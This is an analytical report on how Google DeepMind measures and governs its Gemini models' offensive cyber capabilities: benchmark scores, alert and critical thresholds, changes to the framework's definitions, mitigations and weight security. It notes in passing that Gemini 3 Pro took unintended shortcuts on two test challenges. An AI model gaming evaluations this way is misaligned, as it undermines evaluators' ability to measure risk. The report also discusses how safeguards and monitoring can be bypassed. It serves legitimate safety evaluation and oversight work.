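In the survey, exploitation, delivery, command and control, and installation together account for about 28% of an attack's cost on average. If a model eliminated the cost of the three larger phases but didn't reduce the cost of these four, an attack with this average breakdown would become at most 3.6 times cheaper. A model could therefore do well on many individual tasks and still fall short of the critical level.

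DeepMind uses the formula to help interpret test results and to estimate how effective its mitigations are, and its cybersecurity experts make the final judgement. They don't put test scores directly into the formula, because a model that solves half of the challenges for a skill does not necessarily remove half the cost of a phase. A real attacker also has to check the model's work and deal with its failures. The Gemini 3 Pro report does not include the estimates of cost or automation, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

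Adding up the phases can also underestimate how well a model performs on a whole attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives an example using probabilities of success instead of costs. Multiplying its estimates for each phase of an attack on a company network gives an 8.4% chance of completing the attack. Evidence from tests of whole attacks puts the chance at 60% for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The paper leaves the discrepancy as an open question.

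An error in one phase matters less for costs than for probabilities, because it adds to the total instead of multiplying through the other phases. Still, the example is a good reason to check conclusions about phases against tests of complete attacks. This kind of cost model can also miss savings that come from a higher chance of success. If each attempt costs the same but succeeds twice as often, the attacker pays half as much per successful attack.

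### What defenders can do with it

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted the framework to help defenders as well as measure models. A hospital or a bank can't tell what to change from a high score on a hacking test, but a score for a particular phase of an attack is more useful. Gemini 2.0's relatively good results on operational security, for instance, point to the installation and command-and-control phases. Defenders could respond by looking harder for intruders who switch off security software, misuse legitimate programs already on the machine, or hide their communications in encrypted traffic.

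Security teams can also use the framework to plan realistic exercises. An organisation that expects an attack from a certain group can work out which of that group's known methods AI would make easier. The researchers' example is APT42, an Iranian state-sponsored group that uses elaborate deception to get into the networks of charities, media organisations and universities. A team playing APT42 could use AI to research its targets and write its messages, and see whether the organisation's defences still work.

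The same approach can show how much effort a defence requires of attackers. Some defences work mainly by wasting attackers' time. If a security product forces criminals to rewrite their malware every week, that creates much more work for people who write it by hand than for people who have a model do it. A defence that looks strong against human attackers could therefore lose much of its value once attackers use models.

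AI developers have a related problem when they decide which requests a model should refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests considering, among other things, how far an answer would advance an attack and how much skill the task takes. These two criteria are close to the idea of a bottleneck, though the framework doesn't analyse bottlenecks explicitly. Refusing to help with a step that attackers can easily do themselves inconveniences ordinary users and does little to stop an attack.

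### How reliable is the analysis?

The cost estimates in the published survey come from only ten experts, all of whom worked for Google, and almost half of the attacks had estimates from only one expert. Even specialists' estimates can differ widely in this field. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, before and after a discussion, how AI would change one type of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities, and the spread grew as the AI tasks became harder. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

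Murray and colleagues also reached a different view of where AI helps most. They modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. All four contributed to the increase in risk, and none dominated. AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues emphasised evasion and persistence. The two findings would lead defenders to different priorities, but they don't directly contradict each other, because Murray's comes largely from estimates of real-world risk and Rodriguez's from gaps in existing tests and a small set of challenges.

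Assuming that attackers cost as much as Google employees could also distort the results. In a hypothetical attack, labour costs $400,000 at a salary of $500,000 a year, and servers cost $20,000. The servers are about 5% of the total, so AI could in principle make the attack ten times cheaper by replacing labour. If the attackers earn $50,000 a year instead, the same labour costs $40,000 and the servers are a third of the total, so replacing all the labour would make the attack only three times cheaper. The high salary therefore tends to exaggerate how much AI could save attackers who pay less for labour, at least when they also have large expenses that AI can't reduce.

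Another assumption could instead make the model underestimate how much AI saves attackers. The experts knew what the original attackers had done and estimated the cost of repeating it. Real attackers don't know in advance which approach will work, and they may spend much of their budget on failed ones. If AI helps them find a promising approach sooner, the model would not fully count that saving.

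Past attacks are also an uncertain guide to future ones, because attackers can switch to whatever AI makes cheapest. Suppose AI cuts the cost of one attack from $1 million to $640,000, and the cost of an alternative from $1.2 million to $300,000. Someone tracking only the first attack would see a 36% saving, but an attacker who switches to the second saves 70%. Price indices have a similar problem when people switch to cheaper goods. DeepMind plans to update the basket, which should help, but it can add a new kind of attack only after somebody has observed or anticipated it.

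The 12,000 attempts to use AI are even harder for outsiders to assess because the records belong to Google. Other researchers can't check how Google identified the attempts, how many succeeded, or whether they themselves would have chosen the same seven attack chains. The most careful attackers are probably the least likely to appear in such records. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of what researchers know about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show whether AI or something else caused a change in attacks.

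A public dataset would make these choices easier to test. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes a shared collection of past cyber operations that records the attackers' capabilities, the target's defences and the outcome of each. It also lists analysing attackers' bottlenecks among the projects that researchers should still take on. DeepMind's seven attack chains are a reasonable basis for deciding what to test, but its estimates of how much money a model would save attackers are much less certain.

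## What did Gemini 2.5 do to reach the alert threshold?

The first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google raised the alert when the model could solve only 4 of the 12 hard challenges on the key skills benchmark. A later version solved 6, and Google called the model's aptitude for the hard challenges "surprisingly high" in its June 2025 technical report.

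### The scores

Google labels the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro by date, so 03-25 is the version from 25 March. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant from August 2025 that tests several hypotheses in parallel before answering.

| Version | InterCode-CTF (easy) | In-house (medium) | Hack The Box (hard) | Key skills, easy | Key skills, medium | Key skills, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
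| 2.5 Pro 03-25 | 75/76 | 10/13 | 1/13 | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 |
| 2.5 Pro 05-06 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 5/8 | 13/28 | 4/12 |
| 2.5 Pro, up to 06-05 | 74/76 | 11/13 | 1/13 | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 73/76 | 13/13 | 3/13 | 6/8 | 17/28 | 4/12 |

The key skills benchmark left more room for improvement than the older suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 of the 48 challenges in March, 22 in May and 27 in June.

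Some of these differences are probably luck. On the easy key skills challenges, successive versions solved 6, 5, 7 and 6 out of 8, and the model probably didn't get worse, then better, then worse again. The hard set is almost as small, so its score can also move by a challenge or two by chance. If a model solves a challenge on 2% of its attempts, it has only a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A few challenges like that could raise the score from 4 to 6. The medium set is larger and its score rose with every version, so it is better evidence that the model was improving.

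Google also gives the June scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro "up to version 06-05" without explaining whether they come from one version or combine several. A combined score would tend to be higher, because a challenge would count as solved if any version had solved it.

### Compared with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash

In the text of its June report, Google compares the other models with Gemini 2.5 Pro only in words. It says the Gemini 2.5 models, including the faster and cheaper 2.5 Flash, were significantly more capable than the 2.0 models at all three levels of the key skills benchmark. Google highlighted 2.5 Pro's score on the hard challenges, and the report's table of verdicts covers only 2.5 Pro. A month earlier, Google had reported a significant increase for 2.5 Pro only on the medium and hard challenges.

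The closest numerical comparison is with the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, which solved four medium challenges and at most one hard one. In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than three times as many medium challenges and at least six times as many hard ones. This somewhat overstates the improvement, since Pro is Google's more capable line and the older model could run only 30 commands per attempt. Even so, the gap of ten medium challenges is much larger than the variation between versions of 2.5 Pro.

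Google's own comparison has two further weaknesses. Google left out five challenges for Gemini 2.0 Pro, about a tenth of the benchmark, and warned that the 2.0 results were therefore not directly comparable. It does not say which challenges it left out, so the omission could make 2.0 Pro look better or worse than it was, depending on how hard they were. Google also gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models only 10 to 30, which favours 2.5 Pro.

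The tests used the simple planning harness described earlier. In an appendix to its May model card, Google says staff reviewed the model's actions with the help of AI to check that the tests had worked. They looked for obvious cheating and found none. For the cyber tests, they read at least one successful attempt from each environment, or a failed one if the model had never succeeded. The appendix lists InterCode-CTF, the in-house challenges and Hack The Box as cyber environments, but not the key skills benchmark, which Google used to judge uplift.

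### When Google disclosed the alert

Google first disclosed the alert sometime between 16 April and 9 May 2025. It published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, three weeks after the public could first use the model, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported. In that card, Google listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among its types of testing, but it gave no cyber scores and mentioned no alert. It promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon.

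The card of 9 May contains both the scores and the alert. According to Google, version 03-25 performed cyber tasks well enough "that it has passed our early warning alert threshold". The same card corrects a chart and a set of results from another part of the framework's tests. Google must have published those earlier, so there was probably an edition between the two dates that already disclosed the alert.

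People had therefore been using the model for between three and about six and a half weeks before they could learn that it had reached the alert threshold. Neither card gives the date of the cyber tests, so it is hard to tell whether Google knew the result when it released the model.

By 9 May, Google had already replaced that version. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced version 05-06 on 6 May and wrote that Google was releasing it a couple of weeks early because developers liked the model. A small revision like this would not normally have needed new tests. In the framework's other risk areas, such as biological weapons, Google reasoned that 05-06 was unlikely to reach a critical level because version 03-25 had stayed below the alert thresholds.

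Google could no longer use that reasoning for Cyber Uplift Level 1, so it repeated some of the cyber tests on the new version. This retest was the first visible effect of the alert. The new version solved one fewer easy challenge than its predecessor, two more medium ones and the same number of hard ones. Google concluded that the two versions were roughly equal and that neither had reached the critical level.

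The technical report of 17 June repeated the alert and extended the conclusion to versions up to 06-17, although its summary of scores stops at 06-05. Google also softened its claim about alert thresholds. In May it wrote that if a model stays below one, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. In June it wrote that they were unlikely to reach that level.

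### From the scores to the alert

Google has not published its alert threshold for cyber, but its results narrow down where the threshold lies. Gemini 2.0 must have been below it, because Google wrote that testing Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. Version 03-25 was above it. If the threshold is a score on the key skills benchmark, it is no higher than 6 easy, 11 medium and 4 hard challenges solved.

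Google disclosed more about its alert threshold for machine learning research. It is a particular average score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a human expert several hours. Google set the threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written ones, and this did not trigger an alert.

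The cyber threshold was much more sensitive. A model passed it despite failing two thirds of the hard challenges, even with repeated attempts. An early warning should be this sensitive, and the results match the purpose of the safety buffer. Gemini 2.0 was below the threshold, and the next generation landed between the threshold and the critical level rather than above both. But this is only one generation, and it counts as a success only if Google was right that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level.

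### Why Google decided that the critical level was not reached

Google's main argument is that the hard challenges most resemble real operations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed many of them. Google kept the same conclusion as the scores rose but changed its wording slightly. In May, when the model had solved 4 of 12, Google wrote that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges. In June, after the model had solved 6, Google wrote "many" instead.

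A rough calculation shows why that conclusion is plausible. Suppose the 48 key skills challenges represent equal shares of the cost of an attack, and the model eliminates the full share for every challenge it has ever solved. It has solved 27, so it would eliminate 56% of the cost and make the attack about 2.3 times cheaper. To make the attack ten times cheaper, it would have to solve 44.

Both assumptions are crude, and the estimate could be too high or too low. It overstates the saving when the model solves a challenge only once in 50 attempts, since an attacker would also have to pay for the failures. If the model completes most of a challenge but fails at the last step, the estimate is too low, because the challenge counts as unsolved even though a skilled person could finish it quickly. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the true saving to be a factor of ten rather than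 two, so the scores support Google's verdict fairly well.

The biggest gap in the argument is that Google breaks the scores down by difficulty but not by skill. It says the model improved on several phases of an attack but doesn't name them. How much the model lowers the cost of an attack depends on which 21 challenges it failed. In the survey of 13 past attacks, the installation and command-and-control phases together made up less than 10% of the cost on average. If all of the model's failures had been in those two phases, and it had eliminated the cost of the others, it could have cut the total cost tenfold with the same overall score. That is an extreme case, but scores for each skill would have let outsiders rule out less extreme ones.

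Google also concluded that the model had not reached Cyber Autonomy Level 1, the critical level for cheap or automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. In June, it said this was because the model "cannot consistently complete roughly half" of the medium and hard challenges. The scores suggest the model was less reliable than this wording implies. Across both suites, Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved 34 of the 66 medium and hard challenges, and it may have solved many of the other 32 only occasionally. Fully automating attacks would require a model that succeeds most of the time, and Google has not published how often 2.5 Pro succeeded.

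Google's assessment ended with a forecast that revised models might reach the critical level within months. In its summary, Google wrote only "in the foreseeable future", and it gave no probability with either wording. The forecast was reasonable given how fast the scores were rising. Version 06-05 solved two more hard challenges than version 03-25, from ten weeks earlier, and at that pace the model would have solved all 12 by about January 2026. However, two challenges are a weak basis for a trend, and a model could solve all 12 and still be well short of the critical level, because most of the challenges test a single skill rather than a complete attack.

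### What Deep Think added

When Google presented Deep Think in May 2025, it said it was delaying the wide release to run more safety evaluations and get advice from outside experts. It published the results on 1 August in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google had run its full set of tests partly because of the cyber alert, but also because Deep Think differed so much from earlier versions of 2.5 Pro.

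Deep Think was the first Gemini model to solve all 13 in-house challenges, and it solved three Hack The Box challenges, up from one for 2.5 Pro. Google gave it 10 attempts at each InterCode-CTF and Hack The Box challenge and 20 at each in-house one. Google judged the overall result on the older suite an improvement, but not a substantial one.

Deep Think solved three more medium key skills challenges than were solved in June, but one fewer easy challenge and two fewer hard ones (4, down from 6). Google had since made a few of the challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. On the revised set, Google found that Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro, so the drop in hard challenges solved is no evidence that Deep Think was worse at hacking.

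In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind again gave the Gemini 2.5 models' score as 6 out of 12. Google DeepMind does not say whether this is the June result on the original challenges or a new result on the revised ones. If it is the June result, the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro mixes two versions of the test.

Google concluded that Deep Think still met the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but had reached neither of the two critical levels for cyber. According to the model card, cybersecurity experts make these decisions after reviewing the benchmark scores and reading individual attempts. No fixed score defines the critical level, so outsiders who have only the scores cannot check the experts' decisions.

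Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think. The released version used a slightly different thinking prompt, and Google had also changed how it ran the model so that it could handle longer answers. Google did not think these differences affected its assessment. That is probably true of the prompt, but better handling of long answers could matter more, since earlier Gemini models had struggled with long tasks.

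### Google's response to the alert

In May, Google announced that it was putting a response plan in place, under which it would test its models' cyber abilities more often and speed up its work on mitigations.

The published scores are good evidence of the more frequent testing. Google published key skills scores for 2.5 Pro versions dated 25 March, 6 May and 5 June, and for Deep Think on 1 August. That is about one set every six weeks, although these are the dates of versions and publications, not of the tests. The first version of the framework aimed for a test after every three months of fine-tuning, so Google was testing roughly twice as often.

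The only example of a mitigation in the May card and the June report is a model refusing to answer prompts that would produce dangerous results. By August, Google wrote that it had deployed mitigations for Cyber Uplift Level 1, but it did not describe them.

The same card is far more detailed about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think had passed the alert threshold in that area as well, and Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google therefore described a monitoring system in which software flags suspicious use and people then review it. It also described how it closes abusive accounts and how its testers try to get around the safeguards. Some of these measures may also work against hackers, but Google presents them as protection against weapons of mass destruction. The card gives less detail about cyber partly because Google had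 ruled out the critical level there.

None of the later tests found a Gemini 2.5 model at the critical level. Google reported this in June for the additional tests of 2.5 Pro and in August for Deep Think. In interim results, outside testers also found that Deep Think's cyber abilities were similar to those of earlier models. In November, Google DeepMind confirmed that neither model had reached Cyber Uplift Level 1. By then it had retired InterCode-CTF, the in-house challenges and Hack The Box, because they added little to what it learned from the key skills benchmark.

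## What must Google do when the threshold is reached, and how have the rules changed?

When a Gemini model passes the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, Google has to assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. It does not have to stop developing the model or take it off the market. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google may release it outside the company only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

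The biggest change to the cyber rules came in September 2025, when Google stopped defining the threshold by a tenfold cost reduction and began defining it by expected harm. The new definition is closer to what people fear, but it includes no number that an outsider could check a model against.

### Four versions of the cyber levels

| Version | Level for helping attackers | Level for automated attacks | Recommended security |
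|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Not yet assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper overall | Drastically cuts the cost of whole attacks on poorly defended organisations | Level 2 for both |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Level 2 |
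| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same as 3.0 | None | Level 2+ |

Version 3.1 is the latest on Google DeepMind's public list, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still uses its terms.

Google DeepMind has changed which attackers the definition concerns. Version 1.0 (2024) concerned amateurs who lacked the skill to disrupt something like a power grid. Version 2.0 (February 2025) concerned groups that already had the skill and would save money by using a model. Since version 3.0, the definition hasn't mentioned the attacker. A model that coached beginners could have met the 2024 definition without saving professionals much money, and one that did professionals' routine programming could have met the February 2025 definition while being of little use to beginners.

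Google DeepMind dropped Cyber Autonomy Level 1 in version 3.0 without giving a reason. Automated attacks can still count towards the uplift level if they are high-impact and add enough harm. The footnotes to version 2.0 explained which attacks Google regarded as high-impact, but version 3.0 does not, so it is unclear whether many small attacks can together count as high-impact. A model that let one person extort money from thousands of small firms might therefore not qualify.

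Version 3.1 did not close this gap. It introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm without mitigations. Google must assess the remaining risk before it releases such a model, but doesn't have to make the more formal argument required at a critical level. Google DeepMind set one tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that can evade human oversight, but none for cyber. It may add more levels as its research on threats develops.

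The new levels are good practice because they make Google manage risks before they become severe, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The same argument applies to cyber, where a tracked level could cover the attacks on small organisations that Google stopped covering in 2025. The alert threshold can't cover those attacks because it only signals that a model may be getting close to severe harm.

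### Did the new definition raise the bar?

Expected harm depends on how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Cheaper attacks usually lead to more attempts, so the old and new definitions are related, but either one can be harder to meet.

In an invented example, a group spends $1 million a year on one attack, which causes $400 million of damage on average. A model cuts the cost of an attack to a quarter, so the group can carry out four a year on the same budget, adding $1.2 billion of expected harm. The saving is well short of tenfold, but the model would meet the new definition if "severe" harm began at $1 billion, though not if it began at $2 billion. If it began at $5 billion, even a tenfold saving would fall short, since nine extra attacks would add only $3.6 billion.

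Google also changed the baseline for measuring savings. In version 2.0, the baseline was what attackers could do with the AI tools of 2024. Since version 3.0, it has been what they could do without generative AI, so the help that older models gave now counts. This makes the threshold easier to reach, though probably not by much, because the models of 2024 were bad at hacking.

Other evidence suggests that Google wanted a higher threshold, or at least a narrower one. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and mitigations. The timing is also awkward, because Google changed the definition three months after it forecast that revised Gemini models might meet the old one within months.

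However, no published verdict on Gemini 2.5 depended on the change, because Google had already placed those models below the old level in June and August. The change doesn't seem to have altered the analysis much either. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, the first under the new wording, still focused on how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks.

The threshold for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations clearly rose, because that level no longer exists. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the uplift threshold also rose, because Google has not published how much harm it counts as severe.

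### Is a definition without a number worse?

Google says it made the change to address risks in proportion to their severity. This is a reasonable aim, and cost can be a poor guide to severity. A government that refrains from attacking a rival's power grid because it fears retaliation won't attack just because doing so has become cheaper. A model could also make each attack much more destructive without making it cheaper. The new definition includes that danger, which the old one left out.

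Frontier Risk objects that "severe" can mean almost anything. Its objection concerns the levels for chemical and biological weapons, which differ only in that the tracked level covers "significant" harm and the critical level covers "severe" harm. Google doesn't explain how it tells the two apart. The cyber definition also relies on "severe" without explaining it.

The tenfold figure was not easy to check, since Google kept its cost estimates private. But outsiders could make their own estimates and compare the result with ten. If they arrived at a factor of two, as the rough calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro did, they had some reason to accept Google's verdict. Under the new wording, two experts who fully agree on what a model can do and how attackers would use it can still disagree about whether it has reached the level.

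Any number Google gave for the damage it considers severe would be rough. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies find it hard to set thresholds for advanced cyber risks and to decide when a model has met them. But even a rough range would make Google's verdicts much easier to question, and Google could publish one without revealing anything useful to attackers.

### From alert to release

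Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. After each round of further training, it compares the new version's general benchmark scores and characteristics such as size with earlier ones, and may rerun some of its automated cyber tests. Under version 3.0 of the rules, Google had to do a new risk assessment if performance increased materially. Under version 3.1, it has to do one only if it also believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

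If a model passes the alert threshold, the procedure can have up to seven steps:

1. Alert: the evidence puts the model past the threshold. Under version 3.1, this evidence may include expert opinion as well as test scores.
2. Proximity: Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, and consults outside experts "as needed".
3. Response plan: Google decides what to do. Most plans centre on mitigations.
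4. Mitigations: Google trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, watches for misuse, closes abusive accounts and protects the model from theft.
5. Residual risk assessment: Google estimates the risk that remains. It considers how well the safeguards held up in tests, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones.
6. Safety case: Google sets out an argument, in a form that reviewers can assess, for why the severe risks are now acceptably low.
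7. Decision: what Google calls "the appropriate governance function" accepts or rejects the assessment.

Google requires the last three steps only when a model has reached the critical level. If a model has only passed the alert threshold, Google may stop at a response plan, which for Gemini 2.5 meant more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations.

A safety case depends on its assumptions about the safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards would lead to 20 additional serious attacks a year. If refusals stop 90% of them and monitoring catches half of the rest, one attack remains. But this assumes that monitoring works equally well against people who have already got past the refusals. If the same trick defeats both safeguards, two attacks remain, twice the safety case's estimate. Google therefore includes attempts to break the safeguards in its testing, and may update the safety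 case after release if it learns something new.

Google's commitment to pause has weakened. In version 1.0, Google wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model passed the warning tests before suitable mitigations were ready. In version 2.0, it wrote only that a response plan "may" involve a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no explicit pause clause.

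Some conditions have the effect of a pause, though. Google must have an approved safety case before it releases a model at the critical level externally, and adequate protection against theft before it develops the model further. Version 3.1 is slightly firmer about these conditions because Google removed the words "for example", which introduced them in version 3.0.

It is less clear who makes the decision. In version 2.0, Google named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve response plans. Version 3.1 has a new governance section, but it names no body and mentions only that Google has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures. Frontier Risk points out that readers can't tell who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

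### What "cannot rule out" means

When Google "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a critical level, it applies mitigations as a precaution, as it did for chemical and biological weapons with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This is sensible when tests are uncertain, because if Google waited for proof that a model could do severe harm, the proof might come from an actual attack. It also slightly improves Google's incentives, because weak or incomplete tests make it harder to rule out a critical level and so lead to more precautions.

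The designation's weakness is that Google could apply it to both a model with a 5% chance of being at the critical level and one with an 80% chance. The framework doesn't define the designation for cyber or specify how much doubt is enough to trigger it. In version 3.1, the phrase appears only in the definition of the tracked level for evading oversight.

Small differences in wording can therefore matter a great deal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's October 2026 verdict that the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. This is a weaker claim than being unable to rule out that the model has reached the level. Taken literally, it isn't obviously stronger than the earlier alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which signalled that the level might be close. Like every such verdict, it applies to the model without its safeguards.

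### Protecting the model from theft

Safeguards do little if attackers can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because they can then remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. Google therefore recommends a security level for each critical level.

In version 1.0, Google described its own five security levels, from 0 to 4, but hadn't decided which one each critical level needed. In version 2.0, it switched to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and recommended level 2 for both cyber levels. Measures at this level may include strict control over who can use the model, secure storage and detection of suspicious activity. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels but doesn't commit to the specific measures RAND lists.

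In version 3.1, Google raised the recommendation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The added protection may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups, and round-the-clock incident response. Frontier Risk considers the change especially valuable because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk for AI companies.

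Google writes that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it designed the additional measures for attackers other than states. Google considers higher security unjustified because it would slow innovation, and because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. For models that speed up or automate AI research, it recommends security levels 3 and 4.

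Google's argument depends on defenders adapting quickly. A hospital that takes months to install an update would get little protection from automated defences that other organisations have adopted. But the recommendation is a minimum for the whole industry, and Google writes that its own security may often exceed it.

### Where Google can use its own judgement

Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". According to thezvi, AI companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the overall results, an approach that works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. thezvi finds the major companies' decisions reasonable so far but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

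Google may move the alert threshold for reasons other than restoring a safety buffer that has become too thin. Under version 3.1, a response plan may include updating the threshold after a model has passed it, if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. In practice, this allows Google to raise the threshold.

Google's reason is that the buffer should remain appropriate, which is partly reasonable, because an alert that every new Gemini model triggers doesn't help anyone tell which model is dangerous. But the people who decide that a model is still far from the critical level can use the same judgement to stop the alert. Frontier Risk's general criticism, that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, applies especially here because Google doesn't publish its cyber threshold, so outsiders might never learn that it had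 changed. Google could largely solve this problem by publishing the old and new thresholds with the reason for the change.

Google may also consider other companies' models. If a similarly capable model is already public and has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk, since attackers could use the other one. It applies similar reasoning to security. Under version 2.0, it could relax its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 replaced this condition with one about whether the other models have weaker security.

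The new condition makes it easier for one careless company to lower the standard for everyone. Google replies that many safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them, so a single company achieves little by adopting them alone. That is partly right, but a second model usually gives an attacker some help. If each of two models has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem in an attack, someone who can use both has a 36% chance. The careless company may also improve its safeguards later, which would increase the risk that Google's model adds.

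Finally, Google may skip the full assessment before some limited releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. This requires a safety case, and the governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable even assuming that the model has reached the critical level.

Giving a small group early access can let testers find flaws and defenders fix their systems before attackers get the same tool. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders first, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, though this doesn't mean that it skipped the assessment. A small release can still be unsafe, because a criminal who takes over a tester's account gets the tester's access.

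Despite the exception, the rule is stricter than it was in early 2025. Under version 2.0, Google needed an approved safety case only before making a model generally available. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to external releases of any size.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether Google follows such rules in time. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken public commitments, including one from a 2023 White House meeting, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Kahn and Nolan reported that Google called the accusation "inaccurate". The dispute was about when Google published its results, not whether it had tested the model, but until a report appears, the public can't tell whether the report is late or the assessment wasn't done.

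## How close have later Gemini models come to the critical level?

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next two flagship models after Gemini 2.5 Pro, both passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google judged that neither had reached the level itself. But in October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the level.

Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of the hard challenges on v1 of the key skills benchmark, so Google DeepMind relied on v2, a new set of simulated attacks, to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

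### Gemini 3 Pro on the old benchmark

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. If scores had kept rising at the pace of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains in the spring, they would have reached 10 or 11 by November, so the improvement was fast but roughly on trend.

On two of the 11 challenges it solved, the model found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. DeepMind's experts judged from the transcripts that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. They counted both challenges to be cautious, but without them the score would be 9, still well above 6. Counting them makes sense for an early warning because an attacker will take any route that works, unless a shortcut exists only because of a mistake in the simulation.

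Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools than its predecessors. DeepMind let it search the web, gave it tools for reading long files and running Python on Windows, and allowed it more than the 40 steps per attempt that older models had. DeepMind warns that its results are therefore not strictly comparable with those of older models. It considers measuring the newest model accurately more important than keeping the tests consistent, since older models are further from the critical level.

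DeepMind also lists more attempts among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages, but DeepMind's appendix lists 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra attempts cannot explain the improvement over 2.5 Pro. (In June 2025, Google had given 2.5 Pro only 30 to 50 attempts, so DeepMind has probably tested that model again since.) Web search may explain part of the improvement, because some v1 tasks involve known vulnerabilities, which people describe online. Real attackers can also search the web, so the score with web search is more relevant for judging risk.

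Outside testers found that a similar, earlier version of the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. DeepMind's security team found these results consistent with its own.

### What v2 tests

DeepMind had expected v1 to become too easy. It worked with the company that had helped it make v1 to develop 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack. DeepMind's example has four stages: reconnaissance, exploiting a vulnerability, mapping the network behind it, and exploiting a second vulnerability.

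In a hypothetical challenge of this kind, the target is a delivery company. The model searches the company's public pages and finds a login portal for drivers. It exploits a flaw in the portal to get control of the server, looks for other machines the server can reach, and finds a payroll database. It then needs a second exploit to open the database and read the flag. Each of these steps could be a separate challenge on v1, but on v2 a model that reaches the payroll database and can't open it has not solved the challenge.

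The new set covers all seven attack chains that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, from phishing to cross-site scripting. This reduces the risk that a model looks harmless only because the tests left out the kind of attack it is best at. But the set has only 13 challenges, so unless some of them combine several chains, at least one chain has a single challenge. A model might fail that challenge for reasons that have little to do with the kind of attack it tests.

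### Why v2 decided the verdict

Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. DeepMind called the results preliminary, but wrote that they "confirm" that the model was below the critical level.

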